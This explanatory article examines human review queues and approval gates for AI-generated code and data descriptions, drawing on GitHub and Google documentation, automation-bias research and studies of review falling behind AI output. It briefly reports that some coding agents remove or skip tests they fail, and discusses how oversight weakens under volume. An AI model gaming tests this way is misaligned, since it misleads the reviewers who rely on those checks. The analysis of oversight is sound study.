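# Human review queues, approvals and suggested fixes as oversight of AI-generated changes

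## How an AI-generated change reaches a human approver

A review queue is a list of proposed changes waiting for a person to judge them. Programmers have long used such queues to check one another's code, and many organisations now use them for the work of AI systems too. An AI-generated change is any edit to code, data, settings or text that an AI system wrote. An approval gate is software that stops the change from taking effect until an authorised party accepts it. This arrangement is meant to let AI systems do most of the writing while people make the final decision. The value of that decision depends on what the approver can see and how many changes arrive in a week.

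### From request to merge

In a hypothetical example, customers of a ticket agency complain that their invoices load slowly. Ana, a developer there, gives the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. The agent rewrites the code that fetches invoices, and the page loads faster, but the rewrite also removes a line that checked whether an invoice belonged to the person opening it.

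The agent's work arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can comment on before anyone merges them into the shared code. The pull request shows how the edits differ from the current code, usually with removed lines in red and added lines in green. The missing check therefore appears as one red line among a couple of hundred coloured ones. Some other part of the program might perform the same check, but the pull request won't show that, so a reviewer has to know it already or look for it.

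Automatic tests come next. On GitHub, where the agency keeps its code, they may need a person's permission to run. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the tests do not start by default when Copilot, GitHub's own agent, submits a change. Someone has to click a button, ideally after inspecting the edits, because the system that runs the tests can have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn off the requirement with the setting announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

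The agency's tests all pass. None of them tries to open a stranger's invoice.

A team can require changes to pass tests before merging, but a change can meet this requirement without being fully tested. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check with the status "skipped" satisfies the requirement just as a successful one does. Some agents also remove or skip tests they fail, which Andrea Griffiths of GitHub lists as the first warning sign in her guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*.

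Then the change needs a reviewer. Ana can ask for one by name, or a file that lists the owners of each part of the code can route the request automatically. Here it goes to Ben, who looks after billing. His three formal choices are to comment, approve, or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. He can also suggest the exact wording of a line. If he spots the red line, he can restore the check himself or mention the agent in a comment and have it restore the check.

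At this point, a tool can add a remediation suggestion, which is a proposed fix for a problem it has found. Suppose a security scanner flags the missing check in the pull request and suggests a line to restore it. Ben can accept, edit or dismiss the line. If he accepts it, the pull request contains a second AI-generated change, which needs checking as much as the first. A scanner can also find flaws in code that is already running. Its suggested fix then goes into a new pull request, which goes through the same process from the start.

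The approval gate counts approvals. Because Ana set the agent to work, GitHub does not count her approval of its pull request towards the required number, but it does count Ben's. The team can also have GitHub cancel an approval if the edits change afterwards. GitHub does this by storing the differences Ben approved and comparing them with what is about to merge. Without that option, someone could add new code to a pull request that already has its approvals. Administrators can bypass the gate unless the team extends the rules to them. Since September 2026, the approval of an AI reviewer (an AI system that comments on or approves changes) can also count towards the requirement. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this option, which is off by default and which administrators can limit to certain files.

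Once the change is cleared to merge, somebody merges it, or GitHub does so automatically, and the new invoice page goes live when the agency next updates its site. The pull request remains as a record of comments and decisions. If a customer later opens a stranger's invoice, the agency can find out who approved the code. It will be harder to find out whether Ben read the red line, especially if he approved the change without a written comment.

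### What the approver needs

Ben's approval is oversight only if he can see the change, understand it, has time to review it, and can refuse it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the outcome, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to act well), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Ben's ability to see and understand the change is part of epistemic access, and his ability to refuse it is part of causal power. Time pressure can weaken both. Fitting intentions are a useful addition to the practical conditions, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many changes the team ships has a reason not to look too closely.

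Approvers may be able to refuse a change on paper but not in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a subtler problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): operators may let a system's output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it turns out to have been right. The self-assessment list in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. It also includes a maximum workload per shift, plain-language reasons for each decision, a record of every override, and planted anomalies to test whether operators are still paying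 attention. The EDPS wrote the list for decisions about people rather than for code, but very little in it would need to change for Ben.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example closer to what happens in a crowded queue, in which a hiring manager uses software that marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice looks at the greens first and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could see the answers and had the power to overrule the score. Because the same person was exercising real judgment on some items and none on others,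 it makes little sense to certify a whole queue as "human-reviewed".

The manager's shortcut resembles what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error is following the machine's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that their gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent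 on six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. It gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions.

Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. This is a difficulty for review queues, since a mostly reliable system can raise average performance while making reviewers worse at the rare cases they are there to catch. In a second experiment, neither adding a second crew member nor prompting participants to "verify" reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching participants about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The participants were undergraduates using a simulator, not engineers reading code, but the second crew member's lack of effect is a reason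 to doubt that requiring two approvals doubles the protection.

Habituation is a different process that needs only repetition. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the definition from *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008), which restated the classic account: a response weakens because the stimulus is repeated, not because the senses or muscles are tired. The response can recover over time. In computer security, the problem is called "warning fatigue". According to *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain-imaging study, habituation to repeated warnings can make people less likely to act securely. An approval request that has been harmless two hundred times is a similar stimulus, and researchers have looked for the same decline among reviewers on GitHub.

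### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Of the four conditions, time is the easiest to put numbers on. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review in patent offices, courts and journals, writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C is review capacity, the reviewer time available in that period at that depth.

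Suppose the agency has ten reviewers who can each spare six hours a week, or 60 hours in total. If 200 changes arrive in a week and each needs 15 minutes, reviewing them takes 50 hours, which the team can manage. If 400 arrive, it takes 100 hours. The team can then review 240 properly and leave 160 unread, or spend nine minutes on each. Griffiths's guide allots ten minutes to reviewing an agent's pull request, including three for tracing the most important path through the code, so nine minutes is too short even for that quick routine.

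When reviewers have less time per change, more errors can get through even as the team catches more of them. Suppose one change in twenty is faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones at fifteen minutes per change but only 60% at nine. (These rates are invented.) With 200 changes a week at fifteen minutes each, the team catches eight faulty changes and misses two. With 400 at nine minutes each, it catches twelve and misses eight. Naito makes the general point that institutions see and respond to the errors they catch, so overload can go unnoticed for some time. Research Naito cites suggests that less time does lower quality. Patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

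Naito's main result concerns growth. Let the load W = V × L start at W₀ and grow at a compound rate g each year, and let capacity start at C₀, above the load, and grow in a straight line at a rate a, as it does when an institution hires the same number of people every year. The load then overtakes capacity in finite time, at the moment t\* that satisfies

t\* = [ln(C₀/W₀) + ln(1 + a·t\*)] / ln(1 + g)

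The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, because compound growth eventually passes any straight line. Spare capacity and hiring appear only inside logarithms, so large increases in them delay that point only slightly, while the growth rate is in the denominator.

The agency has 60 hours of capacity and 50 hours of load. If load grows 30% a year, it will exceed a fixed team's capacity in about eight months. Hiring one more reviewer every year extends that to thirteen months. Immediately doubling the team to twenty adds 2.6 years, as doubling a team of any size would. Halving the growth rate adds more time, extending how long the team of twenty would last from a little over three years to a little over six.

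*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. It also cites an estimate that annual growth went from 25% to 59%. At 59%, doubling the number of reviewers would keep up with growth for about a year and a half. Software teams have seen their review load grow too, and according to Griffiths, more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

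Naito concludes that institutions should limit what enters review as well as adding reviewers. The proposal has three parts. A score estimates the burden of each submission from things a clerk could count, such as pages, claims and references, so that nobody has to judge its content before review. A cap fixes the hours reviewers spend, say 100 a week, and unfinished work carries over. Submitters who exceed their allowance or the score's threshold must give up some of their own time. In the version Naito works through, they wait two hours or more per submission at an office that checks their identity. The waiting room would be hard on disabled and distant applicants, and Naito offers it only as proof that such a mechanism could exist, not as a recommendation.

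The cap protects the depth of each review but doesn't shorten the queue, which grows without limit if submissions keep arriving faster than they can be reviewed. In Naito's simulations, the whole package delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn to game the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they could do it in one or two. The package's simple limit on how much each verified person may submit is more robust.

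These durations are not forecasts. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the simulations use assumed ranges. The argument covers only fields where errors do grave harm, a person or organisation is accountable for them, anyone may submit, and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct.

Ana's agency meets only some of those conditions. Tests catch some of what goes wrong, though they missed the problem with the invoices, and strangers can't add to Ben's queue. An open-source project that accepts code from anyone is closer to Naito's case. The agency could also let AI reviewers approve changes, so that review capacity compounds along with the load. But then humans would no longer be giving those approvals, and Naito objects that someone accountable still has to check the AI reviewers. Unlike a patent office, which can't make this choice for its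 applicants, the agency could also run fewer agents whenever it likes, though it would lose some of the output it wanted them for.

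## Google's Knowledge Catalog: approving data descriptions written by an AI agent

AI systems also write descriptions of what an organisation's data means. These descriptions are metadata, or information about data, and are stored in a data catalogue, a searchable index of the organisation's tables and files. Each table's entry lists its columns and explains what they contain. Google Cloud's *Knowledge Catalog overview* gives the example of a column named `txn_qty`, which holds the purchased quantity.

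In Google's Knowledge Catalog, an AI agent can propose metadata and a person can approve it. The approval feature, called governance workflows, was released in preview in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Knowledge Catalog release notes*. One approval can cover a large batch of descriptions, and descriptions can't be tested the way code can.

### What a wrong description does

Suppose Ana's ticket agency has a table of orders with a column named `qty`. An AI agent describes the column as the number of tickets sold, but it actually holds the number ordered, which doesn't change when a customer cancels. A marketing manager asks an AI assistant how many tickets the agency sold in May. The assistant looks up the description, adds up the column and returns a total that includes every cancelled order. No error appears, and the manager has no particular reason to question the total.

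A wrong link can do similar damage. An entry link connects two entries, for example to show that two tables share a customer number and can be combined. If the agency assigned the numbers in one table and a concert hall assigned those in the other, a report that combines them will credit people with tickets that strangers bought.

Google Cloud promotes the catalogue as a way of "grounding" AI agents, or giving them an organisation's own definitions so they don't have to guess. The same guide warns that agents can't tell an official table from a test copy by name alone, and it advises marking the official ones. An agent that relies on the catalogue will reproduce the mistakes in it. Some mistakes might reinforce themselves, because Google's Gemini model writes column descriptions by analysing past queries. If assistants keep querying `qty` as tickets sold, a later run could use those queries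 as evidence for the same description.

### How a proposal reaches an approver

An enrichment agent reads sources such as wikis and chat logs and recommends metadata based on what it finds. According to Google Cloud, when recommendations "require human review instead of auto-publishing", the agent puts them into a batch change request, which groups many edits for a single decision. The rest go straight into the catalogue. The documentation doesn't explain what determines which recommendations need review.

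That is a significant gap, because nobody approves what the agent publishes automatically. Oracle is more explicit about a tool that suggests entries for a company's list of job skills. In Oracle's *Enhancements to the Skills Library Enrichment Advisor Process*, the person who sets up the run chooses the confidence scores that send a suggestion to review or to automatic approval. If that person chooses none, someone has to review every suggestion. Confidence is not the same as harm, though, and a model can be very sure of a description that is wrong in an important table. (Meta sorts code changes by predicted risk instead.)

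A batch that needs review starts with the status "new". Approvers can edit an agent's batch before they decide, whereas only the author can edit a request that a person submitted. If an approver rejects the batch, none of its changes take effect. After an approval, the system applies the changes in the background, and the status becomes "approved" if at least one of them succeeds. If 199 of 200 changes failed, the batch would still count as approved, and the failures would appear in a list of errors. Requests expire after 90 days, so when reviewers can't keep up with the queue, the agency loses some good descriptions but doesn't publish bad ones without review.

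Several requests can be pending for the same entry, and the last one an approver accepts overwrites the others. Google Cloud calls this "last writer wins". A pending request also stays valid if somebody edits the entry directly. At the ticket agency, the agent could propose a batch of changes on Monday, a colleague could correct the description of `qty` on Tuesday, and an approver could put the wrong description back on Wednesday by accepting the batch.

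The approvers are typically data owners or data stewards, who are responsible for the quality of the catalogue. According to Google Cloud's *Knowledge Catalog roles and permissions*, people with read-only access can request changes, but people with the editor role can update entries directly, without approval. If the agency builds its own enrichment agent and runs it under an editor's account, the agent can presumably publish without approval too.

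The documentation treats requester and approver as separate roles but doesn't prohibit one person from holding both. Someone could perhaps start an agent's run and then approve its output. GitHub would not count such an approval for a pull request. DataRobot, which sells software for building and running predictive models, doesn't let the same account create and approve a deployment. In Oracle's *Model Governance*, self-approval is on by default, and an administrator has to switch it off.

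### One approval for 200 descriptions

Suppose the agent proposes a batch of 200 column descriptions for the ticket agency, and ten are wrong, including the one for `qty`. The batch goes to Carla, the agency's data steward.

Google Cloud's *Manage change requests with governance workflows* describes how a reviewer approves a request from a list of pending approvals. She finds its row, opens the "Actions" menu and clicks "Approve", without having to open the request or write anything. To reject it, she has to enter a justification in a dialog box and confirm. Approving a request this way, without an explanation, therefore takes less effort than rejecting it. This is odd if the aim is careful review, although a reason for rejecting does help whoever has to fix the proposal.

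Approving the batch publishes all 200 descriptions. To judge them, Carla would have to compare each one with the data. Looking at a few rows wouldn't show what `qty` means, because a column of small whole numbers could be tickets ordered or tickets sold. She would need to find some cancelled orders and see whether they still have a quantity, or ask the team that maintains the table. She would also want to see the wording that each proposal replaces. Decube, a rival catalogue, has a switch for showing the old wording and highlights the fields that would change, according to its *review a change request*. Google's published format for a change request has no field for the old values, only the proposed ones, so Carla may have to look up the old ones in the entry.

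A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of the 200 descriptions needs ten hours to finish the batch. At ten seconds each, she can finish in about 33 minutes, but she is likely to catch only nonsense and miss plausible sentences that are false.

She might check a sample instead. If she picks 20 descriptions at random and checks them perfectly, the chance that she sees none of the ten wrong ones is

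(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

So about a third of the time she would find nothing wrong and approve the batch with all ten errors in it. She would have to check 51 descriptions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and finding one would not tell her where the other nine are. Sampling works much better against an agent that is often wrong, so it is a reasonable test of whether the agent is working at all. If 50 of the 200 descriptions were false, a sample of 20 would almost certainly contain one, and she could send the whole batch back.

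Her decision applies to the whole batch, so if she rejects it because of a bad description, she also holds up 190 good ones. She can edit the batch before approving it, which is probably the most useful power the design gives her, but she has to know which descriptions to edit. Ten batches of 20, each sent to the team that owns the tables, would suit her better. The reading would take about as long in total, but the readers would already know what `qty` means.

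Vendors tend to present grouping as a convenience. Informatica's *New features and enhancements* (2026), for a competing catalogue, advertises bulk approvals as a way to save time. They do save clicks, but when 200 descriptions need three minutes each, most of that time goes to checking them. An approver who saves much more than the clicking time has skipped some of the checking.

### What the audit trail can establish

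Suppose the agency discovers in June that its sales figure for May was wrong and traces the error to the description of `qty`. According to Google Cloud, the system logs contain requests, justifications and approvers' decisions, with the time of each. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists fields in the change request for its author, its approver, the times it was created and last updated, the proposed change and any reason for rejection. The agency can therefore establish that Carla's account approved that wording on a particular Monday. This helps it assign responsibility and find other batches that the same agent wrote.

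The request can't show that Carla read the description, because it has no field for whether she opened it, which of the 200 proposals she looked at or how long she spent. The times can rule out a careful review but can't confirm one. If the agent created the batch at 10:00 and Carla approved it at 10:04, she had 1.2 seconds per description, which is too little time to check them. If she approved it two days later, on Wednesday, she may have spent that time reviewing it or left it in the list until then.

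Edits are better evidence that a reviewer looked at the descriptions. If Carla rewrote twelve before approving, she must at least have looked at those twelve. But the request has no field for its earlier wording, so an auditor would need some other record to distinguish her sentences from the agent's.

The catalogue also permanently removes requests when they expire, when somebody deletes them or when their target no longer exists. A workflow administrator can delete a request in any state. An organisation that wants to investigate a mistake a year later would be wise to keep its system logs separately.

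DataRobot's controls apply to predictive models rather than descriptions, and they are stricter in some respects. In DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, an administrator chooses which events need approval, such as replacing a model, and at which of four importance levels. The administrator can also name the reviewers, set reminders as often as every 12 hours, and choose what happens if nobody responds, such as cancelling a model replacement after seven days without a review. DataRobot's *Governance* says deployments need no approval by default, so an organisation has to set up these policies itself. The person deploying the model also assigns its importance level, which gives them some influence over whether anyone reviews it, although a policy can require approval for later changes to that level.

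One of these reviews, DataRobot's, doesn't block new deployments. According to its *Model deployment approval workflow*, a new deployment is labeled "NEEDS APPROVAL" but can make predictions while it waits, and DataRobot only recommends contacting an administrator before using it. Changes to an existing deployment do wait for approval. The history lists each change, who made it and who reviewed it, but reviewers don't have to comment. An auditor who finds no comment is in much the same position as one looking at Carla's batch.

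None of this documentation reports how often approvers catch errors such as false descriptions. Google Cloud presents governance reviews as a way to "verify metadata updates before publication", but it doesn't include catching errors among the benefits it lists for the workflows. Those benefits are easier access to data, records for audits, and limits on who may use data or change metadata.

The agency could count how often Carla rejects or edits a batch, but a low rate of changes, such as one description in a hundred, could mean that the agent is very accurate or that she isn't looking closely. To tell which, the agency would need to include descriptions it already knew were false. It could plant ten in a batch, much as the EDPS suggests planting anomalies, and count how many she finds.

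## A software company that doubled its output: what happened to review

Data catalogue vendors publish no figures on what approvers do with the batches they receive. Code review is better documented because GitHub keeps every review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used such records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%.

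The company, unnamed in the study, sells customer support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and put no limit on their use. It gave the researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, access to its data but took no part in the analysis.

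### How much of the increase came from AI

Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would be misleading, because the early users at this company were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools. Comparing everyone's output before and after the email would mix in the effects of anything else that changed that summer.

He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output with the same person's output before they first used AI. They then removed the change seen among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Suppose Ana starts using AI in July and her output rises 30%, while the output of Ben, who doesn't use it, rises 10%. Ben's increase presumably has some cause other than AI, so the estimated effect of AI on Ana's output is about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences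 design, "staggered" because people start on different dates. It assumes that Ana's output would have changed as Ben's did if she hadn't started using AI. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption, but Ana may have started using AI in the same month she decided to work harder.

The company reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the email. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The email itself seems to have had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching roughly double after nine months. The size of AI's effect is uncertain, with estimates of the average increase ranging from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates are statistically weak.

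Pull requests got bigger, with the median growing from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Managers had the largest increase of any group, about 86%, so some of the new code probably came from people who had been writing very little.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

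The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because more developers were active and each one produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the pull requests were longer.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking the human share within months of the email. The share with a human-written review comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with silent approvals stayed at around half.

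These percentages don't show how much the totals changed, so the table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are rough because the shares are rounded and varied from month to month.

| Human review | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

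People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the increased output. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The median reviewer gave about three commented reviews a month both before and after the surge, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. In terms of Naito's capacity condition, the company's capacity for commented review seems to have grown only when more people started reviewing. Meanwhile, the monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

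As with Carla's batch, the data don't show how long anyone spent reading a change before approving it without comment. Many changes need no comment, though, and an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious comment on others.

Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-generated changes less carefully than other changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. These are only correlations, since the AI-labeled work may have been harder or easier than the rest. Still, they suggest that the drop in human review affected the company's code generally.

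At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first edit to merge. That figure fell in early 2026. Among pull requests that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 114 hours at the peak and still more than 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received that kind of review, and late in the period the company had begun to send some through AI review and automatic approval.

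### What merge and revert rates miss

If people were reading less, more faults should get through, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before the surge and 85% at the end, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, developers who merged these changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than developers who merged other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, and the small remaining difference could easily be chance.

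None of these measures would be likely to catch the fault in Ana's invoice page. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, and a team that stopped reading changes would merge nearly everything. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. The missing invoice check could go unnoticed for a year. By then other code might depend on the faster page, so a developer would restore the check rather than revert the whole change. The test for follow-up fixes would miss that repair too, because it covers two weeks at most and counts only fixes by the original author.

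Rates can also stay flat while the number of faults climbs. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 2% of pull requests contain a serious fault, that a commented human review catches half of the faults it covers, and that nothing else catches any. Of 1,000 pull requests, 20 are faulty, and with 39% coverage about 16 faults get through. After the surge there are 3,100 pull requests with 62 faults, and with 21% coverage about 55 get through. The share of pull requests with an uncaught fault rises only from 1.6% to 1.8%, which would be hard to see in a revert rate, but customers would meet more than three times as many faults. Most of the increase comes from volume, since about 50 faults would have got through even if coverage had stayed at 39%.

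In the study, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose an estimated 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing out old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues can't say which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker or incident records.

Maintenance problems take longer to appear than bugs, and the AI-authored code was still new. Its share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, only five months before the data end. Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues link AI-generated code to greater complexity and more rewriting, but in a controlled experiment they also cite, later developers had no more trouble changing code that people had written with AI than code written without it.

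Much of the lost review may have been dispensable. Half of all pull requests were getting silent approvals before the target existed, and if those approvals rarely caught anything, a company could drop many of them with little harm. AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. Or the harm may be real but not yet visible. The flat rates are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues conclude from them. They are weaker evidence that the lost review was useless, because commented review is what shrank as a share, and a reviewer who writes a comment has at least engaged with the change. Review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, and losing that wouldn't show up in a count of reverts. To settle this, the company would have to trace its outages and security problems back to the pull requests that caused them, then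 compare changes that people had commented on with similar changes that nobody had read.

### 655 other firms

The company was an enthusiastic adopter with an unlimited tool budget and many new codebases, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton cover far more firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). Their data come from Jellyfish, which companies use to monitor their engineering work. They also compare firms before and after adoption, making use of differences in when firms adopted.

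*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version of the paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (UA.News) reports that the October version, with data to March 2026, found somewhat smaller effects. Both versions measure changes after firms adopted AI agents.

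| Change after adopting agents | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that the October increase in review time was from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Finished tasks are those that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a work-tracking program. An even earlier version, which Jellyfish described as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also showed no significant increase in the features firms shipped. The borderline gain in November may mean that firms are learning to turn extra code into finished work, but another round of data could change the result again.

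Both studies show code arriving faster than reviewers can easily handle it, but they differ on what reviewers did next. In Chen and Stratton's firms, the average pull request drew more comments, and the share that human reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the extra code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim days later after reading the paper.

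The difference may be due to how much output grew. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose 43.4%, about as much as the amount of code (44%), while labour spent on coding fell 22.7%. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the pool of reviewers grew by half while pull requests tripled. A firm can move people over to review when its output rises by a third, but if output triples it would need to find reviewers elsewhere. New hires are of limited use, because reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data already knew the code in 82.8% of cases. Their average over 655 firms could also include quite a few where review did not keep up with the code.

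Slower review isn't necessarily more careful either. A pull request that takes ten days to merge has spent most of that time waiting. The rise in comments is better evidence of care, but AI reviewers wrote 23.3% of comments by March 2026, according to UA.News. If the 35% increase in October includes AI comments, and firms had none before they adopted agents, then people's own comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04). The near-doubling of requests for corrections is stronger evidence, since a reviewer needs some reason to send a change back.

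Woodruff argues that the bottleneck shows the safeguard is working. Developers submit more pull requests, which are of lower quality according to Chen and Stratton's own model, yet finished work rises only a little and bug reports per developer don't change significantly. On this view, the gap between code and finished work consists largely of problems that reviewers caught. That is plausible, but the gap could have other causes. Jellyfish suggests that design decisions or testing may be holding firms up, or that firms may be using the time AI saves to fix old maintenance problems. Woodruff also concedes that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages. In one of the paper's 21 interviews, however, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company began requiring a senior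 engineer to approve such code.

Other telemetry is better evidence that the bottleneck exists than of what reviewers do in it. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Those from AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, while the weaker ones merged 37% of agents'. One explanation in the article is that an agent's pull request may have no clear owner to push it through. At Microsoft, developers who took up command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests, but *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) leaves open whether the software got better. A survey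 of the company's reviewers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), does not support the idea that AI review removes the volume problem.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. In the standard economic formula, if AI and human effort start out equal and carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26% while human effort stayed the same. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the low elasticity would cap the gain with other weights too.

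A ceiling like that gives companies a strong reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and 341.4% if it accelerates as quickly as coding. Woodruff expects executives to notice the second number. They could respond with smaller changes and better tests, which make a pull request quicker to understand, or they could let AI approve more of the queue. Approval times would fall either way, much as overall waiting times did at the company with the doubling target. Woodruff and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person, and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

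## Reviewers on GitHub: more approvals and fewer comments over time

At the company with the doubling target, many changes stopped getting any human review. A subtler problem would be reviewers who still open every change but pay less attention to each one. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of this among people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months of 2025. As these reviewers gained experience, they approved more and commented less. The study did not measure the code's quality, so it does not show whether they also missed more faults.

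The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Yu and colleagues used the part covering projects with more than 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users and a rough sign of popularity.

### How much approval rose

Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in date order, split them at the midpoint and compared the two halves. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half to 36.8% in the second. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving and 20% didn't change.

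Most reviews were comments without a verdict, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. One pull request can also get several reviews. Suppose Ben comments twice on each of an agent's pull requests before approving it, so his approval rate is one in three. If he later comments only once before approving, his rate rises to one in two, although he approves every pull request in both periods.

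Yu and colleagues also found a larger increase when they pooled all the reviews and sorted them into deciles by the reviewer's experience at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first decile to 42.4% in the last, an increase of 14.5 percentage points. Part of the difference between the two results comes from how the reviews were grouped. If approval rises steadily, a gap of 6.7 points between the halves corresponds to about 12 points between the first and last deciles.

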